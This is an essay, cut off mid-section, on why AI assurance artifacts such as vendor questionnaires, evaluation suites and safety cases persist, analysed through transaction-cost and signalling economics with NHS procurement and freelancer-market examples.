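# Cost Reduction and the Survival of AI Assurance Artifacts

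## Assurance artifacts, the people who use them, and the costs of checking

An assurance artifact is a document, certificate, score or argument offered as evidence that a system or organisation meets some standard. Common ones in the AI market are the questionnaire a vendor fills in before a sale, the score a model earns on a fixed set of tests, and the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular job. All of them let one party judge another's product without examining its inner workings. They also cost money to produce and read, and one hypothesis is that they last mainly when they make it cheaper for both sides to deal with each other.

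Suppose a hospital wants to buy software for reading chest X-rays. The vendor trained the software on images the hospital has never seen and ran tests the hospital did not observe. The vendor probably knows where the software fails. The hospital has a sales presentation, some accuracy figures and many documents.

In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, put £21 million into AI for chest diagnostics at 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed ten of those networks for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025). The networks received an average of 6.6 bids each, and each convened a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others to score them. Every bidder had already cleared a national framework covering medical-device rules, data protection and basic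 cybersecurity. Even so, some panel members said they were not confident they could tell the bids apart. Vendors had sent so much supporting documentation, some of it very technical, that panels risked missing the details that mattered. To cope, some networks had each member read only the criteria in their own field. The programme expected contracts by November 2023, but the three networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024.

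In such a deal, the hospital is the assessor, the party that must decide whether to trust, and the vendor is the assessed party. A regulator can also be an assessor, as can a company that builds its product on somebody else's model. Sometimes a third party, the auditor, is hired to check the vendor's claims. Patients take no part in the deal, but they are harmed if the software misses a tumour. Four of the NHS networks planned to inform patients through posters, leaflets or social media, two had no plans to inform them, and one would do so only if a patient asked. The programme did protect patients in one way, by requiring staff to read each scan themselves before looking at the software's reading. But an artifact that satisfies both hospital and vendor can still serve patients badly, because neither of them bears the full harm of a mistake.

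### When the buyer cannot see quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of how hidden quality affects a market, using the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But if the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average quality falls to 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which buyers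 value at 3*p*/4. This is always less than *p*, so no cars sell. If both sides could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would sell, at an average gain of half a unit of value.

The hospital's case differs from the used-car case because a car owner can keep driving an unsold car, while an AI vendor has no such use for an unsold tool. The careful vendor differs from the careless one in spending more on bigger validation studies, more varied training images, and staff who track failures. If hospitals pay the same for both tools, the careful vendor cannot recover that money and will either stop spending it or leave the market. Akerlof similarly argues that where buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who supplied it.

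The NHS programme did not come near the extreme case of total collapse. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts had their tools running. Only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid in the ten networks won contracts, a result equally consistent with the panels having chosen the best tools or the best-written bids.

Akerlof lists institutions that arise to counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. Assurance artifacts serve the same purpose, but they help only if they are harder for a bad seller to obtain than for a good one, a condition economists study as signalling.

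### What checking costs

Transaction costs are the costs of finding, checking, negotiating and enforcing a deal, apart from the price of the thing traded. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist if people can buy what they need from each other. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, he answered that using a market is costly, and that people often organise work inside a firm to avoid the expense. The NHS networks incurred these costs in holding panel meetings, handling complaints and legal challenges from losing bidders, and getting approvals under each trust's own procedures. Many trusts would not process another trust's forms.

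Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, built a wider theory on this base. In his theory, people choose contracts and organisations to economise on transaction costs, but nobody can think everything through (bounded rationality) and some people will take advantage where they can (opportunism). Bounded rationality affects a radiologist who has a full clinic and a stack of technical annexes to read. A vendor would be opportunistic if it left its worst test result out of a bid.

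The transaction cost that matters most here is the cost of measuring quality. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, uses oranges to explain who does the measuring. An orange is cheap to weigh, but the buyer wants juice, which is hard to measure through the skin. Buyers who pick through a bin measure some oranges several times, whereas a seller who sorts the fruit beforehand measures each orange once. Sorting by the seller is therefore cheaper overall, and competition pushes sellers to do it, provided that they can measure as cheaply as buyers can and that buyers trust the result.

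Buyers in the NHS purchase appear to have repeated one another's checks. Ten networks read an average of 6.6 bids each, or roughly 66 bids from sixteen suppliers, so the average supplier went through much the same examination about four times. A reusable artifact is meant to avoid this duplication.

Two details in Barzel's argument limit the promise. First, he argues that sellers sort goods only finely enough to dissuade buyers from sorting for themselves. A software vendor therefore has reason to supply evidence until the hospital stops asking, which may be well before the hospital has what it needs to know. Second, Barzel observes that most goods have many attributes, and that buyers will keep checking the ones the seller did not sort by. A vendor can measure a tool's accuracy once for all buyers, but that measurement doesn't show whether the tool works with a particular trust's scanners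 and image archive. Panel members complained that vendors paid little attention to this in their bids.

A warranty can also reduce the need for checking before purchase, since the buyer can easily discover faults through use. Barzel notes that guarantees are routine for new cars but not for used ones, apparently because the seller of a used car cannot easily verify the buyer's complaint. Diagnostic software is more like a used car in this respect, because a hospital may learn of a missed tumour a year later or never, and the vendor can always blame the scanner.

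### Questionnaires, test suites and safety cases

A vendor questionnaire is a list of questions that the assessor sends and the vendor's staff answer in writing. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study from the European CAIDX network, compiled eight questions that prospective users of medical AI wanted to put to vendors. These users wanted to know what the tool is for, what it adds to existing practice, what data went into it, how the developer validated it and how somebody might misuse it. A useful answer gives specific details, such as the number of people in the training data, their sex and ethnicity, and the tool's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, advises them to also demand a monitoring plan and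 a documented process for disabling the tool. At the hospital, purchasing staff, security specialists and clinicians may all read the answers, usually each for a different part.

An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests, with scoring rules, that people run on many AI models. For chest software, it might hold several thousand X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and a rule for counting misses and false alarms. Academic researchers, AI developers and testing firms write suites. Developers then publish their scores, which buyers can compare because every model takes the same tests. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026), from Resaro, a company that sells assurance, concentrates on the drawbacks. A medical transcription tool that scored well on clean studio recordings will have to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences on the ward. The score may also cover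 only the underlying model, while the hospital is buying a whole system. Resaro adds that engineers can interpret the numbers, but most of the lawyers and executives who have to approve the purchase cannot.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer or operator writes it, and a regulator or safety officer reads it, ideally to find flaws. For the chest tool, the top claim might be that the software is acceptably safe as a second look for radiologists reading adult X-rays at one hospital. Narrower claims would support it, such as that staff read each X-ray first and that they know the tool's limits. Each of these would need its own evidence.

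The hazard assessments in the NHS programme come close to this. At one site, those doing the assessment asked how the hospital could be sure that staff had completed training before they used the tool, since it did not control each person's access to the diagnostic system. The solution was a formal training log. Those involved recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. The argument for the software's safety would therefore not apply there, even though the software would be identical.

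### Who stands behind the evidence

Any of these artifacts can rest on the vendor's word alone. Self-attestation is a statement by the assessed party about itself that nobody else has checked, and most questionnaire answers start this way. It takes little effort for everyone, including a vendor with something to hide.

In third-party attestation, an outsider vouches for the vendor's claim. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes third-party auditing as an independent examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance against established standards, often ending in a certificate. The hospital then has less to check about the vendor, but it also has to check the auditor. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, therefore wants professional associations for AI auditors that vet applicants,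 investigate complaints and expel members who break the rules.

Direct testing means running the system and looking at what it does. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared the performance of a vendor's sepsis alert with the vendor's reported figures, using records from two emergency departments of a children's health system from January 2021 to April 2024. This is the most direct check a hospital can have on a sales claim, but the health system was already using the alert, so the check could not inform the original purchase. Direct testing also requires data and skilled staff. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their predictive models, while poorer hospitals bought products off the shelf. Resaro expects the same split across the wider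 market, with the organisations least able to absorb an AI failure also the least able to test for one.

### Demand for outside assurance

By most accounts, independent assurers do not have many customers, although they should if checking is expensive and vendors know more than buyers. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (March 2026) found that demand falls short of the value assurance offers, and attributed demand to regulation, liability and market expectations. Later that month, Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarised why demand has stalled: regulators have not made clear what they expect, few organisations know what independent assurance can offer, companies worry about exposing proprietary systems, and the risks of newer systems remain poorly understood. Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026),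 written for an AI insurer, adds that model developers already have their own testing teams.

These lists don't include the price of an audit, which is a minor problem for any theory that puts cost at the centre. They may still reflect cost indirectly. Disclosing model details to an outsider is a burden on the vendor even if nobody bills for it, and Resaro does complain that tests built for a single deployment are expensive and slow.

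Pratt's article also reports on a workshop that Partnership on AI held with the UK's National Physical Laboratory at a standards summit in Glasgow. Of the attendees, 52% identified low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked separately about remedies, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. People who attend a workshop on assurance are likely to think that too little of it is bought, so the 52% is better evidence of what specialists think than of the size of the market. Their preference for legislation matches what assurance firms told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. The firms said that regulators can help drive demand and that many client firms may not realise why outside validation matters.

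Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is more optimistic, describing demand from several sources and companies that deploy AI wanting independent assurance they can cite. Part of its evidence is the $37 billion that enterprises spent on AI in 2025. But that figure measures spending on AI rather than on assurance, and a company can want assurance for some time before paying for it.

Clients pay mostly for work done before a system goes live. Assurers at the Glasgow workshop said that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. This may be because buyers want evidence mainly to get a purchase approved, though some may be doing the monitoring themselves.

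## The claim that cost reduction decides which artifacts survive

If clients buy assurance mainly to get a purchase approved, the artifacts that last should be the ones that get it approved with the least work. This hypothesis could mean that savings for both sides are necessary for an artifact to last, that they are sufficient, or only that they are the most common reason artifacts last.

Under the necessity version of the claim, no artifact survives if it costs either side more than the next best way of doing business. One clear counterexample would refute this, such as a form that hospitals have relied on for fifteen years even though it takes vendors more time than the meetings it replaced.

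On the sufficiency version, any artifact that saves buyers and vendors work will persist as long as it does so. The time limit matters because a rival that requires less work can appear, and the old artifact then saves nothing by comparison. To refute this version, someone would have to find a scheme that buyers and vendors abandoned, or never adopted, while it was still the option requiring the least work from both.

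The main-cause version holds that more artifacts persist because of savings on both sides than for any other single reason, such as a legal mandate or the respectability of a certificate. Because this claim is about proportions, no single case can refute it. Testing it requires counting abandoned schemes as well as surviving ones. If 40 out of 50 surviving schemes saved work for both sides, that supports the claim only if the proportion was lower among abandoned schemes. Schemes whose savings change provide better evidence. If most survivors continue unchanged after the savings disappear, something else is keeping them going.

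### What counts as persistence

A reasonable threshold for survival is five years of use in at least a quarter of the deals a standard's makers designed it for, with some sign that a bad result changes what people do. Age alone is a poor test because a standard can stay on a website for decades without anybody using it. The effect of bad results is the hardest condition to check, because a hospital that files every questionnaire unread can have the same records as one that studies them. Rejected bids, renegotiated terms, delayed launches and new safeguards, such as the NHS site's training log, are better evidence.

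The exact numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them after looking at the cases can make the hypothesis nearly impossible to refute. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster accuses Marxist writers of assuming that every institution in capitalist society survives because it serves capitalism, and of defending that assumption by changing the period over which they judged each institution. A defender of the cost hypothesis could do the same by arguing that an expensive questionnaire will eventually reduce costs, or that a cheap one disappeared only after it stopped being useful. Five years is long enough to exclude many artifacts made for AI. For those, we can tell whether use is growing or shrinking, but not yet whether it lasts.

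### The argument, with fifty buyers

The argument for the hypothesis has three premises: buyers and vendors can each refuse or evade an artifact, each compares it with the next best way of making the deal, and people drop an artifact that costs either side more than that alternative. If the premises are true, any artifact still in use after several years must reduce costs for both sides. That would establish only the necessity version, because the premises explain why expensive artifacts disappear but give no reason to expect anyone to write a cheap one.

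Suppose, for example, that fifty hospitals each review the same vendor's software, and each review takes the hospital 40 hours and the vendor 20. The hospitals spend 2,000 hours and the vendor spends 1,000, for a total of 3,000. Now suppose the vendor instead writes one report for all of them. The vendor spends 300 hours preparing the report and 1 hour per hospital handling it, and each hospital spends 4 hours reading it. The vendor's total falls to 350 hours and the hospitals' to 200, for a combined 550.

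Each hospital saves 36 hours however many others take part, but the vendor saves time only if enough hospitals do. With *n* hospitals, separate reviews take the vendor 20*n* hours and the shared report takes 300 + *n*, so the report saves the vendor time only if 19*n* is more than 300. With fifteen hospitals the vendor spends 15 hours more than it would on separate reviews, and with sixteen it saves 4 hours. Hospitals that insist on a full review anyway don't count towards the sixteen. If the product changes so often that the vendor has to write a new report each year, sixteen hospitals have to use each edition.

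Counting everyone's hours, the report saves time once there are six hospitals. But with fifteen or fewer, a vendor that considers only its own hours would not write it. With ten hospitals, the vendor loses 110 hours while the hospitals save 360. Each hospital could cover its share of the loss by paying for 11 hours of the vendor's time, well below the average of 36 hours it saves. But ten hospitals with separate budgets would have to agree to this, and reaching an agreement is itself a transaction cost.

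The savings also shrink if hospitals read the report and then send their own questions, for instance about their scanners. Suppose each hospital spends two extra hours for every extra hour the vendor spends on its questions, the same ratio as in the separate reviews. The totals for fifty hospitals are then as follows.

| Extra vendor hours per hospital | Vendor's total hours | Hospitals' total hours | Combined hours | Number of hospitals at which the vendor starts to gain |
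|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 200 | 550 | 16 |
| 5 | 600 | 700 | 1,300 | 22 |
| 10 | 850 | 1,200 | 2,050 | 34 |
| 15 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 2,800 | 76 |

The vendor's saving is gone once it spends 13 extra hours per hospital. A hospital still saves time until its own extra work reaches 36 hours, at which point the vendor is spending 18. Hospitals can therefore keep adding questions well after the vendor has lost any reason to produce the report.

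One possible remedy is for hospitals to pay for answers to their own questions. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) discusses a comparable problem in terms of asset specificity, which is how much value an asset loses when it moves to another use or user. Railway companies once owned both the oversized wagons that carried car parts and the racks that held the parts in place. Any car maker could use the wagons, but each rack suited only one firm. After problems arose over the racks, the shippers came to own most of them. A shared report is like a wagon, and an answer about one hospital's image archive is like a rack. Still, a hospital that gets its answers free has little reason to pay.

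### Where the premises are weak

A small vendor can't easily refuse a large hospital network's form without turning down the whole contract. Suppose the form saves the network 5 hours, takes the vendor 60 hours more than the next best check would, and comes with a contract whose profit is worth 500 hours of the vendor's time. The vendor will fill it in. A powerful buyer can therefore keep an artifact in use for years even if it makes more work for the weaker side, as long as the deal is still worth having. The necessity version could be amended to require savings only for the stronger side, but then it would no longer be a claim about both sides.

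Bargaining power can also shift during a deal. Many suppliers may compete at first, but once the winner and the customer have invested in things that are useful only in their dealings with each other, neither has many good alternatives. Williamson calls this the fundamental transformation. A hospital choosing among several tools can ask for a lot of evidence, but after it has trained its staff on one tool and connected that tool to the image archive, the hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers at renewal.

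When the weaker side can't refuse a request, it can often avoid answering it properly. A vendor might paste in old answers or give the form to a junior employee who has never used the product. This reduces the effort enough for the vendor to tolerate the form, which helps keep it in use, but the hospital learns less from the answers.

A legal mandate can keep an artifact in use whatever it costs, so the cost hypothesis should cover only artifacts that people are free not to use. Fama and Jensen (1983) make the same kind of restriction in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They begin their account of which organisations survive with the words "Absent fiat", and they analyse only private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts. Restricting the cost hypothesis this way excludes a good deal, since some of the demand for AI assurance comes from regulation.

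Even people who are free to choose may not compare the alternatives. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms facing an uncertain future tend to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He noted that copying also spares people from making decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. For example, a purchasing officer who ends up with a bad product is easier to blame if they skipped the usual questionnaire.

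If protection from blame counts as a saving, it is hard to think of an artifact that doesn't save somebody something. Williamson quotes this objection to his own field: "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs". He answers that the theory has to yield predictions that could turn out to be false. For assurance artifacts, that means deciding in advance which costs to count, such as hours and fees, and treating protection from blame as a rival explanation.

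The comparison also depends on how the vendor sets its prices. Suppose the vendor's time costs £60 an hour, so answering one hospital's questionnaire costs £1,200. If the vendor adds that sum to the same hospital's bill, the hospital pays for its own questions and has a reason to cut them. The total cost then matters far more than which side does the work. But if the vendor charges all fifty hospitals the same price, each hospital pays only £24 towards its own questionnaire, and the other forty-nine pay the rest. Once all fifty send questionnaires, each hospital pays £1,200 in higher prices but would save only £24 by dropping its own, so the questionnaires can persist even if they are worth far less than they cost.

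Some costs fall on people outside the deal. Granovetter (2005) gives the example of employers who recruit through their workers' friends and relatives, and so benefit from trust they did not pay to create. Similarly, a vendor may save money by using tests that university researchers wrote at public expense. The hospital and the vendor both save, but a count of their hours leaves out the cost of producing the tests and the harm from false passes (good results for inadequate products).

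Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, cites a well-known hypothesis that informal rules are efficient in close-knit groups whose members are well informed and similarly endowed, and whose cooperation does not harm outsiders. The sale of diagnostic software fits these conditions poorly, because the vendor knows more than the hospital, one side may be much larger than the other, and a deal that suits both can harm patients.

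The last premise, that people drop what costs them too much, requires someone who notices the cost and has the authority to act on it. A hospital's security office may write the questions while the vendor's staff answer them and the radiologists wait, so none of them sees the total cost.

Past investments also affect which artifacts survive. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, review the complaint that economists explain business arrangements by present efficiency and neglect their history. They quote Sidney Winter's example of General Motors, whose size he attributed to a long string of past events rather than the current demands of cost minimisation. Similarly, a hospital that has built its templates and supplier database around one questionnaire may be right to keep it, because switching would cost more than it saved. This is consistent with the hypothesis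 if the cost of switching is counted as part of the cost of the alternative. But an artifact can then persist because it came early, even if another would have been cheaper for everyone had they started with it.

### From survival to efficiency

Some economists would reply that people don't have to make these comparisons, because competition determines what survives. In Alchian's account, firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky rather than wise, but an economist who knows which road has petrol can still predict where the traffic will be.

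Fama and Jensen drew the stronger conclusion that the form of organisation that survives is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. If the same were true of assurance artifacts, an artifact's long survival would be good evidence of its low cost.

Alchian's argument is weaker than this claim. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly. A poor questionnaire can survive because the other questionnaires are worse and nobody has written a shared report. Gradual improvement won't necessarily produce one either. Alchian compares trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first. Similarly, the vendor in the example must spend 300 hours on a shared report before it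 saves any. It could shorten its answers to individual hospitals year after year without ever producing that report.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise Alchian's paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) combine the two views. They agree with Alchian that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, but defend predictions that treat firms as if they did, because markets favour the firms that best fit their surroundings.

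That defence is weaker for questionnaires than for firms. Suppose inefficient questionnaires waste 1,000 hours of a vendor's time a year, at £60 an hour. For a vendor with £20 million in revenue, the £60,000 loss is 0.3% of sales. Few vendors will fail because of it, and a competitor with a better process gains only a slight advantage. Competition among firms might take a very long time to remove the waste, if it ever did. In the meantime, somebody has to decide to drop the questionnaire, so the earlier doubts about whether people notice its cost still apply.

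Luck can also explain long survival. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, on average, about a hundred pairs are still playing. If the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs are still going after a thousand years, although the game involves no skill. Alchian concludes that one cannot judge a business's quality from its hundredth birthday without knowing how many businesses started out and what risks they took. Similarly, if hundreds of questionnaires were introduced at the same time, it would be unsurprising for a few to last twenty years even if cost had no influence.

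*The Economies of Scale* (Stigler, 1958) uses survival to find the most efficient size for a firm, which is difficult to work out from cost records. In the survivor technique, a researcher sorts an industry's firms into size classes at two dates and identifies the classes whose market share has grown. If medium-sized breweries made 30% of the beer at the first date and 45% at the second, the researcher infers that medium size is efficient. A researcher could apply the same method to questionnaires, certificates and shared reports by comparing the share of deals that used each of them at two dates five years apart.

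The inference is open to dispute. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) presents survivor estimates for British industry and gives the main criticism, which is that market success often depends on other things. Atack, discussing the technique's use in economic history, adds that its estimates are only descriptive even when its assumptions hold. A certificate's share of deals might grow because it saves work, because a large customer began to demand it, or because a law changed. The technique would give the same result in each case.

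Philosophers call an explanation functional if it explains a practice by its effects, as in the claim that hospitals use a questionnaire because it saves time. Critics object that a useful effect doesn't explain a practice unless some process leads from the effect back to the practice. Sociologists have raised this objection against economists who assume that efficient arrangements prevail. They ask what pressure removes the inefficient ones, how strong it is, and whether anybody had the means to set up the efficient one. Foss and Klein, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to the economists, concede that theorists of the firm tend to assert rather than demonstrate that the arrangements they observe are efficient.

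Alchian's theory answers part of the objection because it includes a process in which losses remove firms and others copy the ones that remain. He also separates the chance that somebody tries a practice from the chance that it survives once tried. The sufficiency version treats the two as the same. For example, shared reports might save everyone time and still be rare because no vendor will risk the first 300 hours.

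Williamson replies by predicting which arrangements will be used for which kinds of transaction, then checking those predictions. By 1988 he considered the evidence on firms and contracts broadly favourable. He accepted that economic organisation serves many purposes and proposed cost saving only as the main one. His position supports looking for a main cause, but not the view that savings are always necessary or always enough for survival.

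The fifty-buyer example yields predictions of the kind he wanted. Shared reports should be common where many buyers ask a vendor the same things, and rare where a vendor has few customers or every customer needs different answers. As buyers add questions, vendors should lose interest before the buyers do. If a report became much more expensive to produce while the law and buyers' expectations stayed the same, vendors with few customers should give it up first. If they kept producing it at a loss, habit or fear of losing sales would be a better explanation than cost.

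## How much a check tells the assessor

A shared report that saves fifty hospitals and their vendor 2,450 hours of work may not help anyone spot a bad product. Its value as evidence depends on how much a result changes the odds that the vendor is adequate, which is called its discriminating power. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an adequate vendor passes divided by the chance that an inadequate one does. Under Bayes' rule, an assessor who sees a pass should multiply their earlier odds by this ratio.

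Suppose 80% of vendors are adequate and 98% of those pass a check. The odds that a vendor is adequate start at 4 to 1. If 90% of inadequate vendors also pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. A pass moves the odds to about 4.4 to 1 and raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to about 81%. If only 30% of inadequate vendors pass, the ratio is about 3.3, and a pass moves the odds to about 13 to 1 and confidence to about 93%. For 1,000 vendors, the two checks compare as follows.

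| | Weak check (90% of inadequate vendors pass) | Strong check (30% of inadequate vendors pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate vendors that pass | 784 | 784 |
| Inadequate vendors that pass | 180 | 60 |
| Adequate vendors that fail | 16 | 16 |
| Inadequate vendors that fail | 20 | 140 |
| Chance that a passing vendor is adequate | 81% | 93% |
| Chance that a failing vendor is adequate | 44% | 10% |

Adequate vendors are equally likely to pass either check, so they have no reason to complain about the weak one. Assessors will also struggle to tell the checks apart, because the difference is in the false-pass rate, which they can measure only by finding out which of the vendors they accepted were bad.

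The overall pass rate is easier to count, and it limits how much anyone can learn from a result. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a share *q* of vendors pass, a pass/fail result carries at most −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*) bits. That is 1 bit when half pass and about 0.29 bits when 95% pass.

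Many results carry much less information than the maximum. A coin toss splits vendors evenly but reveals nothing about them. In the example, the assessor starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a vendor is adequate. The strong check removes 0.34 bits on average, and the weak check removes 0.017, a twentieth as much.

A high pass rate is fine if nearly every vendor is adequate. If 95% of vendors are adequate and the check fails exactly the other 5%, the assessor learns which vendors are adequate. But if 95% pass when only 80% are adequate, at least 15 of every 20 inadequate vendors pass.

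### The price of a false pass

A weak check may still be worth using if it is cheap enough. Suppose that replacing the strong check with the weak one saves $3,000 per vendor, and that the hospital would buy from any vendor that passes. The false-pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, and 20% of vendors are inadequate, so the switch adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 false passes per vendor checked. The hospital therefore saves $3,000 / 0.12 = $25,000 for each additional false pass, and the switch loses money if an inadequate vendor costs the hospital more than that.

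The break-even point depends heavily on the share of inadequate vendors in the market. If only 5% are inadequate, it rises to $100,000. A check that makes sense among well-established vendors may therefore be a poor choice in a new market full of untested ones. The share of inadequate vendors can also grow once vendors learn that nearly everyone passes.

This calculation counts all the harm, but the hospital and vendor may not. Suppose a bad vendor does $100,000 of damage and patients bear 80% of it. The weak check then adds $12,000 of expected damage per vendor checked, of which the hospital and vendor bear $2,400. They save $3,000, so together they gain $600, while patients lose $9,600. The hospital and vendor could both understand these figures and still prefer the weak check. A bad vendor has an even stronger reason to prefer the weak check, since the vendor gains a sale.

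### When a low cost does no harm

An artifact can become cheaper without telling the assessor less. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that employers can learn from a qualification applicants choose to acquire only if it costs less for able applicants than for less able ones. Otherwise, all applicants face the same choice and make it the same way. Spence's costs include time and mental strain as well as money.

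In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and able workers produce 2. Education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker will choose not to reach *y*\* if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and an able worker will choose to reach it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then tell the two groups apart perfectly.

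Now suppose employers lower the requirement from 1.9 to 1.1. Able workers save 0.4 each and employers learn just as much, so the extra education was wasted. But if the requirement drops to 0.9, a less able worker gains 1.1 by meeting it, compared with 1 for staying out. Everyone then meets it and employers learn nothing, even though meeting it still costs less able workers twice as much. A difference in cost is necessary for a check to separate good types from bad, but it is not sufficient. The reward for passing must also be more than the good type's cost and less than the bad type's.

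Suppose that passing a check wins an AI vendor a contract with a profit of $50,000. A careful vendor already keeps records of its validation work, so it can assemble the evidence for $2,000. The check still distinguishes it from a careless vendor if the careless one would have to spend $60,000, either on doing the work properly or on faking it and risking a penalty. But if the careless vendor can produce equally convincing evidence for $10,000, both will submit evidence and the check won't distinguish them, even though the careless vendor spends five times as much.

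Spence also assumes that employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs. A hospital that never learns of its missed tumours could keep trusting an uninformative document for years.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Language models created a test of Spence's condition by making one signal, the written job proposal, almost effortless to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

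A language model scored how well each proposal fitted its job on nine criteria, with double weight on the five that concerned tailoring. Proposals copied almost entirely from the same worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. The measure of effort was the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher on how well a proposal was tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Applicants who spent longer tended to write better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal, but employers could still learn something from it because only some applicants made the effort.

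From late March to July 2024, the same relative improvement was worth only $14.85. Freelancer.com had introduced a tool in April 2023 that wrote a tailored proposal in one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would earn five stars, although effort, which employers could not see, still did.

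This is good evidence that a signal can lose its value when it becomes easy to fake, although other things changed too, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The model assumes that effort is less of a burden for able workers, so it estimates how much Spence's mechanism matters but doesn't test whether it exists.

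Employers in the simulation hired weaker workers but paid lower prices, and their overall benefit rose by less than 1%, while workers' benefit fell by 4%. An assessor can therefore lose a useful signal and have little reason to restore it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same writing tool, which was available only to freelancers on certain membership plans. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. The correlation between hearing back and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but relying on it makes getting started harder for newcomers. Overall hiring and job completion did not detectably change.

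Whether easier writing makes text less informative depends on whom it helps. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, though mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Giving writers access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average. But evaluators became more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them much more than the non-experts. Perhaps those experts had struggled to show their knowledge in English.

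These findings help clarify Goodhart's law, often quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from a 1975 article on monetary policy, was more cautious: any observed statistical regularity is likely to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". For an assurance artifact, the regularity is the link between passing and being adequate. A likelihood ratio estimated when nothing depended on the result may be wrong once vendors can win contracts by passing.

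However, freelancers had a reason to tailor their proposals long before ChatGPT, and tailoring remained a useful signal throughout 2021 and most of 2022. It lost much of its value only when it became easy to imitate. Rewards give bad vendors a motive to imitate good ones, but they will do so only if the reward is worth the effort.

### What certifiers choose to reveal

A certifier that can measure quality accurately may still prefer to reveal little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

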